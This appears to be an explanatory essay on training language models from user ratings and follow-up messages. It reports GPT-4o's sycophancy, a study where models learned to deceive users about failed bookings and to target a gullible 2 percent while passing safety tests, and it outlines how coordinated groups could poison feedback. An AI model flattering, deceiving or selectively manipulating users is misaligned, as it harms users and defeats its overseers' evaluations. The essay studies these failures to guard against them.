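On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Three days later, it began to withdraw the update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

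OpenAI's update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside changes to memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward that had been holding sycophancy in check. Ratings can favour agreeable responses, so they probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. The company didn't publish a comparison with and without the ratings, so nobody outside it can tell how much they contributed.

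Users' approval also influenced the decision to release. Before the launch, a small group of users tried the new model, and OpenAI looked at their ratings, their choices between pairs of responses and how much they used it. These users seemed to like the model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy, and it relied on the users' reactions and released the model. It later called this the wrong decision.

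The second mistake is more instructive because testing whether people are pleased will not reveal the problem in a model that has learned to please them. OpenAI has since said that it will block a launch over a model's behaviour even when the live tests look good, and that it is adding tests for sycophancy. These checks may work because they don't depend on the same users' approval.

*Position* (2026) argues that when preference labels reward affirmation, models learn to confuse emotional support with endorsement of what the user believes. For example, someone frightened of a neighbour may need sympathy, but not confirmation that the neighbour is spying on them. The user may rate both kinds of response highly.

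Neither of OpenAI's accounts mentions training on follow-up messages. A method that scores these messages as positive or negative could well produce the same result, since users can also express pleasure in words. A method that trains on the content of the messages is less likely to encourage flattery, because few users ask for more of it. But it can learn false corrections from users who insist on them.

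### Models that target the users most open to it

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues ran an early test of how extreme a model's behavior might become when it is trained to get good ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training. In each round, they collected thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings of the latest version from simulated users and retrained it on those ratings with KTO.

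In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave it good ratings when it encouraged them. In another, users asked for a booking, but the booking tool failed and they couldn't see the error. Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to encourage the users in the first setting and to tell many of those in the second that their booking had gone through.

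These simulated users rewarded bad behaviour by design, so it isn't very surprising that training produced it. Williams and colleagues got a more important result when they made only 2 percent of the therapy users reward encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their character descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. This happened even when the descriptions didn't call them gullible.

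The training procedure does not distinguish this targeting from ordinary personalisation, because learning that one user likes short emails and learning that another gives high ratings for encouragement to take drugs both raise the average rating. The targeting is also hard to detect from averages. The model that targeted the 2 percent scored no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

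Williams and colleagues then had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove conversations in which the chatbot behaved harmfully from the training data. This often helped, but not reliably. In the booking task, the model stopped lying about bookings and started talking users out of making them, for example by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter had removed the lies but not this subtler manipulation, so training reinforced it.

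Adding safety examples worked less well. Even when they made up 75 percent of the training data, the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting hardly declined. The model's scores on safety tests did improve, so a developer who relied on those tests would have been falsely reassured.

### What real ratings reward

Real ratings show a similar but less extreme pattern. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used language models to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, for ones that could distort a user's beliefs or value judgements, or lead the user to act against their own values. The most common severe risk, that of distorting the user's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000.

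They then examined more than 500,000 rated conversations. Those with a moderate or severe risk of any of these harms got a larger share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which the user seemed to have actually adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average when users had acted against their values, for instance by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it.

This fits the tenant who was grateful until the eviction notice came. But the last group's low ratings partly follow from how Sharma and colleagues identified it, since the signs they looked for often included regret. The high ratings also don't prove that the risky responses caused the approval, because people who come to an assistant for reassurance may rate it generously whatever it writes.

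They also tested whether an ordinary reward model would correct for this. The model, which Anthropic had trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless responses, picked the best of up to 32 responses to each of 360 prompts designed to elicit the problem. Its choices were about as likely to be disempowering as responses picked at random. A general quality score is therefore a better constraint than raw approval, but it may not reduce a harm it wasn't trained to detect.

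### Judging a response after its consequences

If users can't judge a response when they receive it, a developer could ask them again later. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes an easier version, in which a language model simulates what would happen next and the evaluator judges the response after seeing the result.

Let s be the facts that matter, such as whether a television really has the resolution the user needs. Let z be the user's state of mind after the conversation, which determines what they do. EU(s, z) is how well things then turn out for the user on average. A rating given straight after the conversation reflects

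foresight value = E[ EU(s, z) ], with s drawn from the user's beliefs

The assistant can raise this number by making the user more optimistic, for example by saying that the television has the right resolution when it doesn't. A judgement given after the simulated outcome reflects

hindsight value = E[ EU(s, z) ], with s drawn from the simulator's beliefs

The simulator doesn't receive what the assistant told the user, so a false claim can't change its beliefs. The assistant can raise the hindsight value through z only by leading the user to a better decision.

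Liang and colleagues trained small Llama models as shopping assistants on both kinds of judgement. A larger Llama model played the customers, simulated the outcomes and compared the assistants. The researchers then had 200 people try the assistants. Each person had a requirement for a product, asked the assistant about the options, and decided whether to buy. They rated the assistant, then rated it again after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

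| | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained on judgements after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility, at most 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

Utility was −1 for a product that failed the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and between 0 and 1 for a suitable product, depending on whether a cheaper one would also have met the requirement. The first ratings were almost identical, so a developer who collected only those would have seen no reason to prefer the second assistant.

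The shop was a favourable test because a table listed every product's true features. For the question about withholding rent, the simulator would need accurate information about the local law. If it wrongly treated withholding rent as legal, it would simulate a good outcome and reward the wrong advice. The assistant could therefore learn the simulator's mistakes even though it would gain nothing by deceiving the simulator.

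Feedback based on real consequences avoids this problem but takes longer to collect. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a browser extension that asks people to rate a conversation with an assistant, and to rate it again after a related event. If someone plans a trip with ChatGPT, for example, an emailed booking confirmation can trigger the second request.

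Eight people used the extension for two weeks and gave second ratings for 71 conversations. Their trust in the responses changed, mostly downwards, and they said this was because they had checked the results or reconsidered their options. The study was small and measured six qualities, so the modest evidence for a change in trust (p = 0.045) could be due to chance. It does show that delayed ratings are practical to collect, but the researchers didn't train a model on them.

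Some outcomes can be checked without asking for anyone's opinion. *Future-as-Label* (2026) trains models to make forecasts using only information from before an event, then rewards them according to how the event turned out. A failed build or a missed deadline could provide a similar training signal for an assistant. But many requests, such as one for a polite email to a landlord, have no outcome that settles whether the response was good.

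Waiting for feedback also slows training. Cursor can update its model every few hours because most users react to an edit within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will be judging a finished result. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the GPT-4o update, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight, but didn't say how it would measure that satisfaction.

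### Whose reactions count

Even accurate reactions can mislead if they come from an unusual group of users. The hearts in Meta's experiment clustered in conversations where people bonded with the assistant, asked for recommendations or worked on personal writing. Training on these hearts changed the assistant's tone for everyone, including the great majority who never give a heart.

Follow-up messages cover more people, but complaints outnumber praise, and people who have long conversations count for more. Someone who sends ten messages produces nine follow-ups, someone who sends two produces one, and someone who leaves after the first response produces none. If a developer weights every follow-up equally in training, the first person has nine times the influence of the second.

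A developer can correct for some of this by giving each user the same total weight or by limiting how many examples come from one source, but no weighting can recover the opinions of users who left without reacting. Nie and colleagues made sure that at least 10 percent of their sampled conversations were at the first turn, and let no single AI character supply more than 3 percent. A selection rule that seems neutral can also skew the sample. When they picked the prompts on which responses scored worst, they got four times too many role-play and romantic conversations, because their reward model gave lower scores in long conversations.

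The group that reacts can also change over time. The share of rated Claude conversations with a risk of disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025. One explanation Sharma and colleagues consider is that better models make fewer obvious mistakes, so people have less reason to rate ordinary work, and emotional conversations make up more of those that are rated. A developer could mistake such a shift for a change in what users want.

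Users may not know that their reactions shape a model. Han and colleagues analysed Meta's conversations without users' identities, under the platform's terms of service, after an internal review. Sharma and colleagues report that Anthropic keeps conversations longer if users have rated them. Gebreegziabher and colleagues instead built a browser extension that asks for permission each time before it shares browsing history, and shows which period the request covers.

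### People who steer a model on purpose

In the public logs, some users praised harmful answers to encourage the model to go further. Williams and colleagues warn that users could deliberately give feedback that trains a model to behave harmfully, perhaps only towards people with a particular profile.

This is easier when ratings are rare. If one response in 1,000 normally gets a heart, a group that adds 1,000 hearts matches the total from a million ordinary responses. Those hearts would be only 1 percent of the 100,000 in Meta's training data, but the group could supply most of the hearts on a narrow subject that few other people ask about. Neither Williams and colleagues nor Han and colleagues measured how many people it would take to change a deployed model.

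Follow-up messages could give such a group more control than hearts, which can only reward something the model has already written. A message such as "You should have recommended this brand" specifies what to change, and a method that trains on the content of messages can use it to produce the answer the group wants. WildFeedback and RLHI both instruct the model that writes the improved response to keep it safe. That may stop dangerous instructions, but a request to favour one brand of heater doesn't look unsafe.

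Han and colleagues found that their reward model marked down some justified refusals, because users rarely give a refusal a heart. Removing the examples that caused this with a small safety classifier helped only slightly. They kept the examples and relied on the separate safety score instead, but safety violations still rose by more than a percentage point.

Filters that check one conversation at a time will miss coordinated praise, since each message may be harmless on its own. Limiting how much any one account can contribute would help against a single persistent user, but not against someone with many accounts. For claims that anyone can verify, such as whether a heater is safe to use indoors, checking the answer is a better defence than counting how many people liked it.
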